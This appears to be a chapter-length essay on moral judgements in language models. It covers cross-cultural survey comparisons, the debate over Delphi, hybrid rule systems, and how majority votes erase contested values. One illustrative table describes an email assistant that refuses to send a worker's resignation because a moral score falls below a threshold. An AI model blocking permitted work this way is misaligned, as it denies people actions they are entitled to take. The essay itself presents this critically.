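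People also write more about what is disputed or unusual. They rarely post that they followed a rule everyone accepts, such as not stealing, but they do ask a Reddit forum whether they behaved badly when somebody thinks they did. English text often mentions political violence in connection with non-English-speaking countries, and Ramezani and Xu warn that a model might infer from this that people there find it justifiable. Text about a country may also come from outsiders, so an English sentence about marriage in Pakistan could record a Pakistani's opinion or an American's impression of Pakistanis. Ramezani and Xu acknowledge that their results cannot distinguish the two.

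Before training, developers usually filter the text to remove spam and offensive material, and deciding what is offensive is partly a moral judgement. For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate social media comments on a five-point scale. People in Arab countries and Latin America gave the highest average ratings, and people in East Asia and Oceania the lowest. They also found that popular software for detecting toxic language agrees more with raters from some regions than with others, so text filtered with it reflects those regions' judgements more closely. A crude filter that deletes every page containing a slur also deletes pages where the people it was aimed at quote it to complain.

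### Asking a model about a named country

To find out whose opinions a model contains, researchers usually compare it with international surveys. The World Values Survey asks people to rate how justifiable 19 kinds of behaviour are, including divorce, euthanasia and cheating on taxes, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). A 2013 survey by the Pew Research Center asked whether eight kinds of behaviour were morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. The comparison has four steps:

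1. Average the answers in each country and rescale them to run from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable).
2. Give the model pairs of sentences that name the country, such as "In Egypt, getting a divorce is right" and "In Egypt, getting a divorce is wrong".
3. Subtract the log probability of the disapproving ending from that of the approving one, and average the result over five pairs of endings.
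4. Compute the correlation between the model's scores and the survey's over all combinations of country and topic.

If a model gives "right" a probability of 0.002 and "wrong" a probability of 0.004, that pair contributes log(0.002/0.004), or about −0.69.

Ramezani and Xu used this method on models from 2018 to 2022. When they named no country, GPT-3's scores correlated at 0.85 with the answers of the 234 online participants whom Schramowski and colleagues had surveyed in English. When they named each of 55 countries in turn, the correlation with the World Values Survey was 0.41. The two figures are not directly comparable because they come from different questions. The first set includes killing people, which nearly everybody condemns, while the second includes divorce and abortion, on which views are harder to predict even for one country.

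GPT-3 also did better on rich Western countries than on others. Relative to its other scores, it rated wife-beating, parents beating children and political violence as more acceptable in the other countries than people there did. A stereotype could produce such errors. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* explains that a model with little information about a culture tends to fill the gaps with patterns from its dominant training data. But GPT-3 also rated homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage as less acceptable in the West than people there did.

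Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, repeated the test on about twenty models. They used World Values Survey data on 19 topics in 55 countries and Pew data on eight topics in 39 countries. The table shows some of the correlations.

| Model | World Values Survey | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
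| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.33 | −0.60 |

Llama 3.3 may contain information about national moral opinion that the test missed. The researchers could not get log probabilities from OpenAI's chat models, so they asked those models for a number between −1 and 1 and used sentence probabilities for the rest. They acknowledge that this rules out a direct comparison. Llama 2's correlation of −0.60 with the Pew data also suggests a problem with the method. A model with no relevant information should score close to zero, so this result means that Llama 2's probabilities tracked people's opinions in reverse.

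The newest models in the table date from 2024. Models have since become much better at recalling facts, and a country's average opinion of divorce is such a fact, so current models would probably do better.

### How much of the correlation is about countries?

A model can achieve a high correlation in this test without any information about differences between countries. In this invented example, the model gives both countries the same score.

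| Topic | Survey, country A | Survey, country B | Model, both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Cheating on taxes | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Divorce | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

The correlation is 0.93 because most of the variation is between topics and the model gets the topics right. But the model misses the only difference between the countries.

The same problem affects an experiment in which Ramezani and Xu trained GPT-2 on survey answers. Training on answers from 44 countries raised its correlation with 11 other countries' answers from 0.23 to 0.76. GPT-2 could have achieved much of this by repeating each topic's average, since the training data covered every topic. When they left out four topics instead of 11 countries, the correlation rose only from 0.29 to 0.51. Training also lowered GPT-2's correlation with the English-speaking participants' answers from 0.80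 to about 0.7.

A better approach is to measure how much a model's scores vary between countries. A companion study, *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025), did this for five small models, each with fewer than a billion weights. The average variance between countries was 0.075 in the World Values Survey and between 0.004 and 0.021 in the models, which is at most 28% of the survey's variance. The gap was largest on the topics that divide countries most. For homosexuality, the variance was 0.209 in the survey and 0.002 in the scores from BLOOM, a multilingual model.

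The researchers say the models seem to reflect a rather liberal view, like that of WEIRD societies. BLOOM rated homosexuality at 0.87, against a survey average of −0.40. But its average over all 19 topics was 0.47, and those topics include stealing, taking bribes and wife-beating, which liberals do not approve of. A general tendency to prefer approving sentences would explain BLOOM's scores better than liberal values. Results from such small models are also weak evidence about current systems, and large models may not lose as much of the variation.

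### What a national average leaves out

A model can match a national average and still miss what people in the country think. If half the people in one country rate divorce at 5 and half at 6, while half the people in another rate it at 1 and half at 10, both countries average 5.5, even though the second is sharply divided.

How researchers compute the average also matters. Mohammadi and colleagues replaced missing answers, including "don't know", with 0 before averaging, to keep them from distorting the results. On a scale from 1 to 10, this would count a person who declines to answer as stricter than one who says "never justifiable". If 80% of people answer 5 and the rest decline, the average falls from 5 to 4. People are probably most likely to decline on sensitive topics such as homosexuality, where an accurate average matters most.

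The model's scores depend on how the prompts are worded. Ramezani and Xu got substantially worse results when their sentences began "People in Egypt believe" instead of "In Egypt". This may explain why they and the companion study got conflicting results for GPT-2 Medium. Both used the same edition of the World Values Survey to test whether the model's scores vary most on the topics that countries disagree about most, but Ramezani and Xu found a correlation of 0.73 and the companion study found −0.20. The main difference seems to be that the companion study averaged the two wordings, although it also measured variation by variance instead of standard deviation. Because the result changes this much between two reasonable versions of the test, we can learn very little from it about GPT-2's moral outlook.

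Finally, people in the same country do not all share a culture. In Davani and colleagues' ratings, differences between individuals explained 39.5% of the variance, and differences between countries only 2.9%. Participants had to be fluent in English, which probably made the countries look more alike than they are, and judging rude comments is only one kind of moral judgement. Even so, the gap is large enough that a Nigerian rater's nationality would be a poor guide to their ratings. A model that treats every Nigerian as the average Nigerian would often be wrong about a Nigerian user's moral views.

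### Moral directions in several languages

Researchers can also look for cultural differences by changing the language instead of naming a country. If Chinese text reflects Chinese moral opinions, a moral direction computed from Chinese sentences might rank actions differently from one computed from English sentences.

Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues ran an early test in *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?* (2022), computing moral directions from the multilingual model XLM-R in English, Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese. The scores in any two languages had a correlation of at least 0.92. This is weak evidence for a shared human morality, because the model's developers had trained its sentence embeddings to place translations close together. An Arabic sentence and its English translation would therefore get similar scores even if Arabic and English speakers disagreed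 about the action.

The same researchers then trained new embeddings without matching translations to each other. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) compared XLM-R with five models, each trained mainly on one language.

| Correlation with English scores | Separate models | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.89 | 0.95 |
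| Chinese | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Czech | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.86 |

German and Chinese scores were closer to the English ones in the multilingual model, XLM-R, which the researchers suggest may show interference from English. The evidence is weak, because Czech and Arabic show no such effect. XLM-R was also trained on far less Czech and Arabic text than the separate models were, so its scores in those languages may be less reliable.

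The test was also unlikely to find cultural differences because the researchers used machine translations of verbs and phrases from the original English study, which were not meant to distinguish between cultures. They also gave the models a questionnaire on moral foundations and compared the answers with those of people in different countries. They conclude that the models' moral biases differ between languages, but that these differences do not necessarily match those between people.

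*Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* gave ethical dilemmas to three chat models in six languages, including Hindi and Swahili. GPT-4 was the most consistent across languages, while ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B showed significant bias in languages other than English. Consistency is good if it means that Swahili speakers get answers of the same quality as English speakers, but a model would also be consistent if it gave the typical American answer in all six languages.

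### Knowing a view and adopting it by default

In the tests with named countries, the model has to report what a group thinks, which may differ from the view the model expresses when nobody names a group. Similarly, a Dutch anthropologist who has lived in Pakistan for years might predict Pakistani opinion very accurately and still advise her friends according to Dutch values.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average rating of divorce is 0.6 in the Netherlands and −0.7 in Pakistan. A model that returns exactly these numbers when asked about the two countries passes the first test perfectly. A woman in Lahore then asks it, without saying where she lives, whether leaving her husband would be wrong. Its answer corresponds to a rating of 0.5, which is 0.1 from the Dutch average and 1.2 from the Pakistani one. The model had accurate information about Pakistani opinion, but nothing in the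 question led it to use it.

To test which values OpenAI's GPT expresses by default, Atari and colleagues gave it questions from the World Values Survey, collected 1,000 answers to each, and compared the averages with those of 65 countries. The questions covered trust, politics and religion as well as morality. GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain and Australia. They were furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

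For each country, the researchers also computed how strongly GPT's answers correlated with people's. This similarity fell as a country's cultural distance from the United States increased, with a correlation of −0.70 across 49 countries. It correlated more strongly with income per head, at 0.85, so the study does not show whether GPT resembled Americans in particular or people in rich countries generally. GPT was also an outlier in some respects, so even the countries it most resembled were not necessarily very similar to it.

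A model's cultural default can also affect its answers to questions that seem purely factual. When Atari and colleagues asked GPT to list ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…", it mostly listed personal characteristics, such as being athletic or hard-working. People in less WEIRD societies more often describe themselves by their family and social roles. Most people are not Westerners, but GPT described the average person as one when the prompt named no country.

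This study dates from 2023, so its figures should not be applied to current models. But better factual recall alone would not correct a default, because the problem in the Lahore example was not a lack of information. The default also matters more than the named-country tests for most systems that use moral scores, because nobody specifies which country's opinion to apply when a filter scores a sentence or an artificial conscience scores a command in a game.

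Matching the local average would not always be an improvement. In a country where many people accept wife-beating, a model that adopted the average view would be more tolerant of it. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia's *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?* therefore assesses how closely models' answers match the values of WEIRD countries separately from whether the answers conflict with human rights principles.

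### What later training does to the default

A model trained only to predict text expresses different moral views depending on the prompt. It can continue a sermon as a preacher would and a forum post as an angry teenager would, and its default is the most likely continuation of the prompt. Training it as an assistant, on human feedback or written principles, also gives influence to the people who compare its answers and the people who write the principles. Most users ask for help without naming a culture, so they get the model's default, which this training directly changes.

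Later training probably selects among patterns already in the model more than it creates new ones. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* compared seven models before and after such training. It concludes that the arrangement of the moral foundations emerges from the original training text and that later training "selectively" rewires it. This evidence is about how the models separate foundations such as care and loyalty, not which of them their answers favour.

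Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, provide more direct evidence about defaults in recent models. They tested 22 instruction-tuned models on 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, killing a gang's leader is the only way to save its hostages. To reduce the effect of wording, they asked about each dilemma 60 times, using three forms of the question and both orders of the options.

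For 19 of the 22 models, the median probability of breaking the rule was below one half. Newer models from Meta, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly kept to the rules more firmly than older ones. Researchers who used the same kind of dilemma in 2023 found models much more undecided. Later training is a likely cause of this change, but the newer models also differ in size and in their original training text, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect.

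The firmer default does not clearly match people's opinions. Sauter and Schirmer put 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, then classified the answers of each model and of the people as a group as keeping the rule, breaking it or undecided. GPT-4o mini agreed with the people most often, on 65% of the dilemmas, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 50%, a difference of only three dilemmas.

Changing the details of the dilemmas also affected models and people differently. People were 12 percentage points more likely to accept breaking the rule when family members or friends replaced strangers, and 8 points more likely when the benefits of breaking it were spelled out. For most models, spelling out the benefits had the larger effect. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was also a poor guide to whether its answers would change as theirs did. Checking that a model gives the popular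 answer about the hostages therefore would not show a developer how it answers when one of them is the user's daughter.

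## Whether predicting moral judgements amounts to issuing them

Jiang and colleagues maintain that Delphi predicts what people would judge to be wrong. Talat and colleagues reply that a system which answers "it's wrong" issues a moral judgement, whatever its developers intend. A bad answer is a wrong prediction on the first view, but on the second it is bad moral guidance for which somebody has to take responsibility.

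### The two arguments

The developers defended Delphi in their revised preprint and again in the journal version. Their defence has four premises:

1. Delphi's answers report what people judge to be right or wrong, not what is right or wrong.
2. Somebody can report moral opinions without endorsing them, as the social scientists who run the World Values Survey do.
3. Learning from many people's verdicts leaves less room for the researchers' own values than writing rules would.
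4. People's judgements about particular cases are a sound starting point for ethics, as John Rawls argued in 1951.

They conclude that Delphi does not prescribe how people should act, and that ethicists could build on what it learns.

The critics' argument also has four premises:

1. The Norm Bank mixes moral judgements with other kinds, such as health advice and religious rules.
2. "It's wrong" is a claim about how people ought to act, so a system that generates such answers issues moral judgements.
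3. An opinion is not correct just because most people hold it.
4. Whoever issues moral judgements should be able to answer for them, and Delphi cannot.

Critics of Delphi conclude that researchers should not automate moral judgement in this way. Its developers accept that popular opinion can be wrong, so the main disagreement is about whether Delphi's answers are reports of popular moral opinion or moral judgements in their own right.

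### Reports and rulings

Jiang and colleagues class "abandoning babies is bad" as a prescriptive statement, and Delphi's answers have the same form. That form doesn't settle whether Delphi is issuing moral judgements, because context can show that a plain statement is a forecast, as when a weather app displays "rain at four". Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022) reports that the public demo labelled each answer as "automatically extrapolated from a survey of US crowd workers".

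A survey report shows how opinion divides, whereas Delphi returns a single verdict. If 55% of people condemn an action, "it's wrong" leaves out the opinion of the other 45%. Two of Delphi's researchers, Le Bras and Choi, had also worked on *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020), which collected 625,000 judgements on 32,000 real-life anecdotes and kept the distribution of judgements for each one.

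A survey also reports answers that people gave, whereas Delphi extrapolates. Delphi rated practising the drums acceptable at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30, an opinion that probably nobody holds. Such examples don't show that Delphi issues moral judgements, since it could be predicting people's judgements and getting some wrong, but they do show that a user cannot tell which of its answers describe anyone's view.

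The developers did not always treat the answers as forecasts. Talat and colleagues note that the first version of the paper listed four stages for a machine ethics system, ending with "judge". The paper also marked in bold the answers that three of its authors considered approximately correct, including one that you shouldn't drink coffee if you're pregnant, on which medical opinion is divided. To test a forecast, the authors would have had to check whether people agree with the answer, not whether they did themselves.

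### What counts as a moral judgement

Delphi answered "It's bad" to "drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy" and "you shouldn't" to "drinking coffee if you're Mormon". Talat and colleagues object that the first is about health and the second about the rules of one religion. Questions with "should" are also ambiguous. "Should I do my homework?" can be about what I want, what would serve my goals or what the rules require, and they regard only the last as a possible ethical question.

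The developers included etiquette on the grounds that no coherent boundary separates moral rules from conventions. That reason does not extend to allergies. It may be too strong even for manners, because the annotators in Liga and colleagues' study could tell moral differences between actions from differences in prudence or etiquette, at least in clear cases.

Mixing different kinds of judgement in one verdict matters most when a program acts on it. A kitchen robot should warn its owner about soy milk but refuse to slip it into an allergic guest's coffee. The word "bad" does not distinguish the two cases. Nautilus reports that Delphi called getting a fecal transplant, an effective medical treatment, "disgusting" and answered "It's wrong" to "Do something disgusting", so a program that combined the two answers would reject the treatment.

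This objection shows that Delphi describes disapproval of many kinds rather than moral opinion in particular. But its answers could still be descriptions, so the critics need their other premises to show that it issues rulings.

### How much room the researchers' values have

Jiang and colleagues argue that society has no consensus on general moral principles, so scientists alone should not choose them. But people also disagree about particular cases, so a researcher who trains a model on the most common verdict has chosen whose view counts.

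Their premise is still partly right, because no team could choose 1.7 million verdicts individually, as it could ten rules. But the developers did choose the sources, and they included Social Bias Frames partly to reduce racist and sexist answers, which is a good aim and also a moral one. They concede in the journal version that complete neutrality may be impossible.

The values that remain are also harder to see. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2022 paper led by Talat that criticises training methods that are meant to be ethical but leave the values they encode unstated. Anyone can read a rule such as "do not deceive" and object to it, but it is much harder to find out how a particular group of verdicts affected 11 billion weights. Training a model on examples therefore probably gives the researchers less influence than writing rules would, but makes their remaining influence harder to challenge.

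### Rawls's decision procedure

In Jiang and colleagues' account, the procedure Rawls proposed in 1951 has four steps:

1. Collect many people's judgements on a variety of moral situations.
2. Look for patterns that people share, so as to set aside individual biases.
3. Formulate these patterns as general principles, which Rawls called explications.
4. Apply the principles to new situations.

Rawls never carried out this procedure, and the developers present Delphi as a way of doing so on a large scale. But Rawls wanted *considered* judgements, which people make carefully and without a personal stake in the outcome, whereas most of the Norm Bank comes from crowdworkers' basic rules of thumb. Delphi also skips the third step, because it goes from old verdicts to new ones without producing principles. Critics therefore have only its verdicts to examine, without the stated principles that Rawls's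 procedure would let them dispute.

The two sides also disagree about what averaging can achieve. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the average of many people's guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues argue that morality has no single, verifiable answer of this kind, and that treating it as if it did is a category error. The developers take no position on whether a moral truth exists, but they suggest that averaging might approach it if it does, much as averaging guesses can approach the number of marbles in a jar.

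Suppose there is a moral truth. Person i's verdict can then be written as

vᵢ = T + B + eᵢ,

where T is the correct value, B is a bias that everybody shares and eᵢ is that person's own error. Averaging over more people makes the personal errors cancel out, but it leaves B unchanged. With invented numbers on a scale from −1 to 1, let T be −0.8, B be 0.6 and a typical personal error be 0.5. The average of 10,000 verdicts will almost certainly be within 0.02 of −0.2, which is very precise and badly wrong.

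Talat and colleagues give examples of shared bias, including American justifications of slavery and present-day discrimination against Roma people, which most people in some parts of Europe support. The objection works whether or not moral truths exist, so the critics do not need the claim about a category error, which many philosophers would dispute. Nautilus adds that a sample representative of all humanity could make Delphi's judgements more disturbing, so describing opinion more accurately would not necessarily make Delphi a better guide to action.

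The critics also argue that a description of moral judgements normally includes conflicting ones, but guidance must be consistent. Jiang and colleagues answer that a procedure can start from conflicting judgements and end with consistent principles, as moral philosophers often try to do. This is a good defence of a procedure that resolves conflicts, but Delphi has no step for doing so. For example, it condemned torturing a cat "in secret" but accepted torturing one "if others don't see it".

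### When a description gains normative force

To compare different uses of the same prediction, suppose 70% of annotators judge it wrong to quit a job without notice, and a worker whose employer has stopped paying her wants to leave today.

| Use | What she gets | What becomes of the other 30%'s view |
|---|---|---|
| Survey report | "70% of respondents judged this wrong" | She can see that it exists, and may share it |
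| Advice tool | "It's wrong" | She does not see it, but she can still quit |
| Agent that acts on the score | Her email assistant refuses to send the resignation | It has no effect on what the assistant does |

The 70% is a descriptive fact in all three cases. It leads to a norm only when someone adds the rule that one should not do what most people condemn. The survey report does not include that rule. The worker using the advice tool may add it herself, especially if she takes the tool for an authority. The agent's developer added it by setting a threshold below which the assistant refuses. Predicting a moral judgement is therefore not the same as issuing one, but a developer who makes a system act on its predictions makes it issue judgements as well.

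So Talat and colleagues go too far when they claim that providing ethical judgements is normative "regardless of context". But the comparison with the World Values Survey justifies only part of what Delphi's developers do. They oppose using Delphi to make decisions for people and warned the demo's users that it was for research only, but they also recommend it as a component of other AI systems. When Delphi chose between sentences for a story, its verdict determined what the reader would see, rather than giving the reader information to consider.

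Even a survey report may influence opinion. Jiang and colleagues cite the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's finding that people are more likely to say others should avoid an action if they believe most people avoid it. Neither side tested how strongly Delphi's answers affected opinion. The demo had received over four million queries by the time of the revised preprint, so even a small effect on each user could have mattered.

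### Who answers for a verdict

A crowdworker who calls an action wrong can explain the verdict, defend it or take it back. Talat and colleagues argue that training a model on such verdicts removes this possibility. Delphi combines the workers' verdicts into new ones that no worker gave or can control, and the developers don't endorse those either. They point out that European data protection law lets people challenge some automated decisions, but someone using an autonomous system that contains Delphi would have little opportunity to do so.

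Their premise is too strong if it means that the system itself must be able to answer for its verdicts. An etiquette guide's author can defend the advice printed in it. Similarly, people affected by a verdict need a person or organisation that can give reasons for it and change it. Delphi's users had no such person or organisation, but a company running a similar system could fill that role through an appeals process.

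An appeals process would not fully satisfy the critics, who hold that a society forms its ethics through continual debate and dissent. They call deriving norms from existing judgements "populism without democracy". The phrase fits the email assistant well, since people who disagree with the majority have no say in what it does, but it fits a research demo less well because users can ignore the answers.

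Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, extended the criticism of Delphi to other models that predict moral judgements from text. In the journal version of the Delphi paper, Jiang and colleagues cite this follow-up for the view that morality is too personal for anyone to build into machines, and respond that societies share many moral rules. That is a reasonable answer to an argument from disagreement, but the objection about accountability applies even where people agree. Even if everybody agrees that theft is wrong, a person whose message a filter mistakes for a plan to steal still needs somebody to complain to.

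As an alternative, Talat and colleagues recommend treating AI safety more like car safety. A seat belt prevents injuries without moral reasoning, and developers could likewise add specific safeguards and leave moral decisions to people. This works well for hazards that developers can specify in advance, but less well for a text generator, which can cause harm in too many ways to list. A general filter for harmful text still depends on somebody's judgement of what is harmful. The developers also argue that AI systems operate too fast and at too large a scale for people to supervise them closely enough. Simple safeguards can therefore replace some uses of moral scores, but probably not all.

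### The human-rights test

The developers' remedy for shared prejudice is to add top-down principles. Rawls made a similar change in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he argued that ethical theory must "work from both ends", with principles and judgements each correcting the other.

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for bias with 8,094 statements that combine 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities. They assumed that everybody has all these rights and counted any output from Delphi that contradicted this as evidence of bias. Delphi failed on 1.3% of the statements, or about 105.

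Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" reduced the failure rate to 0.2%, so many of the original failures may not be denials that people are entitled to something. "Homeless people have the right to own property" can be read as a claim about how the world treats homeless people, in which case disagreement may be sad but accurate.

The test could also underestimate bias. Agreement is the correct answer for most of the statements, and Delphi tends to agree with such statements, as its answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire showed. Agreeing with everything would give a good score, though not a perfect one, because a few of the statements describe abuses such as slavery. Statements about abstract rights may also fail to reveal biases in everyday cases. Delphi failed on only 0.2% of the statements about religious groups, yet Nautilus found that it accepted telling a Christian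 that God does not exist and condemned telling a Muslim the same thing.

### Delphi+

To reduce the failures, the developers selected 78,131 queries that people had typed into the demo, many of them about race, gender or other identities. They asked at least three annotators to check Delphi's answer to each query and correct it if it was wrong, which produced about 200,000 new examples. They then trained a new model, Delphi+, on these examples and the Norm Bank. The table shows how often each model failed on the original wording, by type of identity.

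| Identity | Delphi | Delphi+ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.30% | 0.68% |
| Wealth or class | 6.07% | 2.02% |
| Continent of origin | 2.96% | 2.30% |
| Country of origin | 1.81% | 1.10% |
| Race or ethnicity | 0.63% | 0.13% |
| Religion | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Gender | 0% | 0% |

The extra training roughly halved the failures without making Delphi+ noticeably worse on the Norm Bank. The increase for religion may be due to a single extra failure. With the "should" wording, failures were already rare, and the overall rate fell from 0.19% to 0.14%.

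This correction is useful, but it added no principles. The journal version calls it an approximation of a top-down measure because the researchers chose which gaps to fill. In a footnote to the preprint, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the approach "is still bottom-up", since crowdworkers supplied the verdicts. The correction can improve Delphi's answers only where they are more prejudiced than the annotators, because annotators who share a prejudice will see nothing to correct.

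### The hybrid and its ten rules

The hybrid version of Delphi does include explicit principles. It applies ten hand-written rules based on the work of the philosopher Bernard Gert, including rules against killing, causing pain, disabling and deceiving. A separate common-sense model infers what an action is likely to involve, and the system searches those inferences for words related to the rules. It then looks for the most consistent set among the rules' verdicts and Delphi's.

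The system then decides which verdicts to keep. For each verdict i, xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps it and 0 if not, and wᵢ is its weight. For each contradictory pair, xᵢⱼ is 1 if the system drops at least one of the two and 0 if it keeps both. The system maximises

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ,

and takes a majority vote among the verdicts it has kept. Jiang and colleagues set the weight at 3 for Delphi's verdicts on the whole action and its paraphrases, and at 1 for its verdicts on the parts and for the rules.

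These weights favour Delphi over the rules. When the system drops a verdict, it loses that verdict's weight and gains one point for each kept verdict that contradicts it. It therefore gains by dropping a rule's verdict once two kept verdicts contradict it, but gains by dropping Delphi's verdict on the whole action only once four do. A rule can produce several verdicts, which helps it, but the system can still overrule "do not kill". A principle meant to protect people from a prejudiced majority should not depend on how many verdicts support it.

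The developers also chose the weights based on their performance on development data, and tested the hybrid against annotators' labels. Each label in the new test set was the majority view of five people. They therefore gave the rules whatever influence helped the system agree with popular opinion. The rules can then correct answers almost everybody would reject, such as approval of genocide that creates jobs, but the test cannot show whether they correct a prejudice most annotators share, because such a correction would count as an error.

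### Reflective equilibrium or correction

The developers chose Gert's rules themselves. They say the choice "is not an endorsement of any specific moral framework" and that other rules would also work. That is fair for a demonstration, but anyone who deployed the hybrid would have to choose a set of rules, and the developers had turned to learning from examples partly to avoid that choice. Nautilus also favours adding principles. It lists maximising utility, respecting rights and duties, and imitating a virtuous person as options, but doesn't settle on one.

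Gert's rules also depend more on popular opinion than the phrase "from above" suggests. He aimed to describe the moral system that most thoughtful people already use implicitly, so his rules summarise common judgements. They are more useful for catching Delphi's inconsistencies than for challenging what most people believe.

Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the result of adjusting principles and judgements to each other until they fit. Someone who believes that lying is always wrong might judge it right to lie to a murderer about where his intended victim is hiding, and might then add an exception to the principle. Someone who accepts equal pay for equal work might realise that he has been judging it fair to pay women less, and give up that judgement. Either change affects how the person decides later cases.

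Delphi+ changes the judgements permanently but has no explicit principles to adjust. The hybrid can discard either a rule's verdict or one of Delphi's, which looks more like mutual adjustment, but this affects only the current query and leaves the ten rules and Delphi unchanged. Even if the hybrid discarded the verdict of "do not deceive" in a thousand cases of white lies, it would not add an exception to the rule.

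Both systems are therefore useful corrections rather than reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi alone does not complete both ends of the process, and they present the two systems as a first step. In the next step, people would have to examine the conflicts, decide in each case whether the rule or the verdict was mistaken, and record why. The hybrid could help because it already marks verdicts that contradict each other.

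## How a contested value becomes fixed in a representation

A contested value is a value, or a ranking of values, on which informed people persistently disagree. Judgements about eating meat involve one, because people differ in how they weigh animals' lives against human interests. When Schramowski and colleagues asked whether one should eat meat, their 29 students split evenly, while about 90% of their 234 online participants said yes. A program that uses BERT's moral direction receives only a score of −0.6, which doesn't show this disagreement. The disagreement can be lost when researchers choose the cases, word the question, combine the answers or train the model, and later when developers set a threshold or use the model's output to label new data.

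### Choosing and wording the question

Schramowski and colleagues took five highly approved and five highly condemned verbs from an earlier model's results and added 13 that lay in between. They then added context, turning "eat" into "eat meat" and "eat humans". This covers the range from good to bad, but they did not search for issues that divide people. If few of the cases in a test are contested, a model can get all of them wrong and still match people well overall.

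The phrase "eating meat" covers a factory-farmed chicken, a hunted deer and a stew a host cooked for guests. Someone who objects only to factory farming has to give one answer for all three.

The participants answered "Should I eat meat?" with yes or no. Suppose that of 100 people, 20 think we ought to eat meat for our health, 60 think it is optional and 20 think it is wrong. If the question is "Is it okay to eat meat?", 80 say yes, which gives a score of 0.6 on the scale from −1 to 1. If the question is "Should I eat meat?", the 60 may well say no, since they think nobody has to, and the score would then be −0.6 even though nobody has changed their mind.

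Wording affects models' verdicts too. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four language models on everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Their verdicts were fairly stable under surface edits but highly sensitive to changes in point of view. A model's verdict on a quarrel may therefore depend on which person describes it.

### Majority votes and averages

Suppose 60% of people think eating meat is okay and 40% think it is wrong. If a dataset records only the majority's answer, the label is "okay", the same as if everyone agreed. With a small panel of randomly chosen annotators, the label will sometimes record the minority view by chance.

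| Annotators | Chance that the label is "okay" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 101 | 98% |

Hiring more annotators is normally good practice because it reduces random error. But when a majority vote decides each label, it also makes it more certain that a view held by 40% of people will be missing from the labels.

The harm to the minority depends on whether the same people are always in it. If a different 40% of people disagrees with each of 100 labels, the average person agrees with 60, but if the same 40% disagrees every time, those people agree with none. Fraser and colleagues warn that the views lost in Delphi's training may belong disproportionately to historically marginalised groups.

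Majority voting has also been criticised for making labelled datasets less consistent, which can happen even when each annotator's own labels are consistent.

| | Harming animals without need is wrong | Eating meat harms animals without need | Eating meat is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

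The majority accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A model trained on the bottom row learns a combination of views that none of the three people holds.

Averages keep more information. If approval counts as 1 and disapproval as −1, the average is 2p − 1, where p is the share of people who approve, so a 60/40 split gives 0.2 and unanimous approval gives 1. But when people can also give answers in between, a divided population and an indifferent one can have the same mean. The mean is 0 if half the people answer −1 and half answer 1, and also if everybody answers 0. If the question were about eating meat, a canteen that stopped serving it would anger half of the first population and nobody in the second. The standard deviation, which measures spread around the mean, is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

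The students' score of 0.0 for eating meat means their answers were split, because they could answer only yes or no. But some may have found the question trivial and answered at random.

An average also depends on how the researcher combines groups. The combined score for eating meat is about 0.7 if each of the 263 students and online participants counts equally, but 0.4 if each group counts equally. Counting each person equally nearly hides the students' disagreement because there were so few students.

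### What training does with a split

Models that learn to predict labels usually do so by minimising a loss called cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the label in the data. Let q be the probability that the model gives to "okay". If the dataset keeps every annotator's verdict, the average loss for a 60/40 split is

L(q) = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q).

Suppose 60% of annotators label an action "okay", and a model gives that label a probability of q. If the model is trained on the individual labels, its average cross-entropy loss is smallest when q = 0.6, so a well-trained model's probabilities would preserve the split. If the researchers take a majority vote first, the loss is −log q, which keeps falling as q approaches 1. It is 0.51 when q = 0.6 and 0.01 when q = 0.99. Training therefore pushes the model towards a certainty that the annotators as a group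 did not have.

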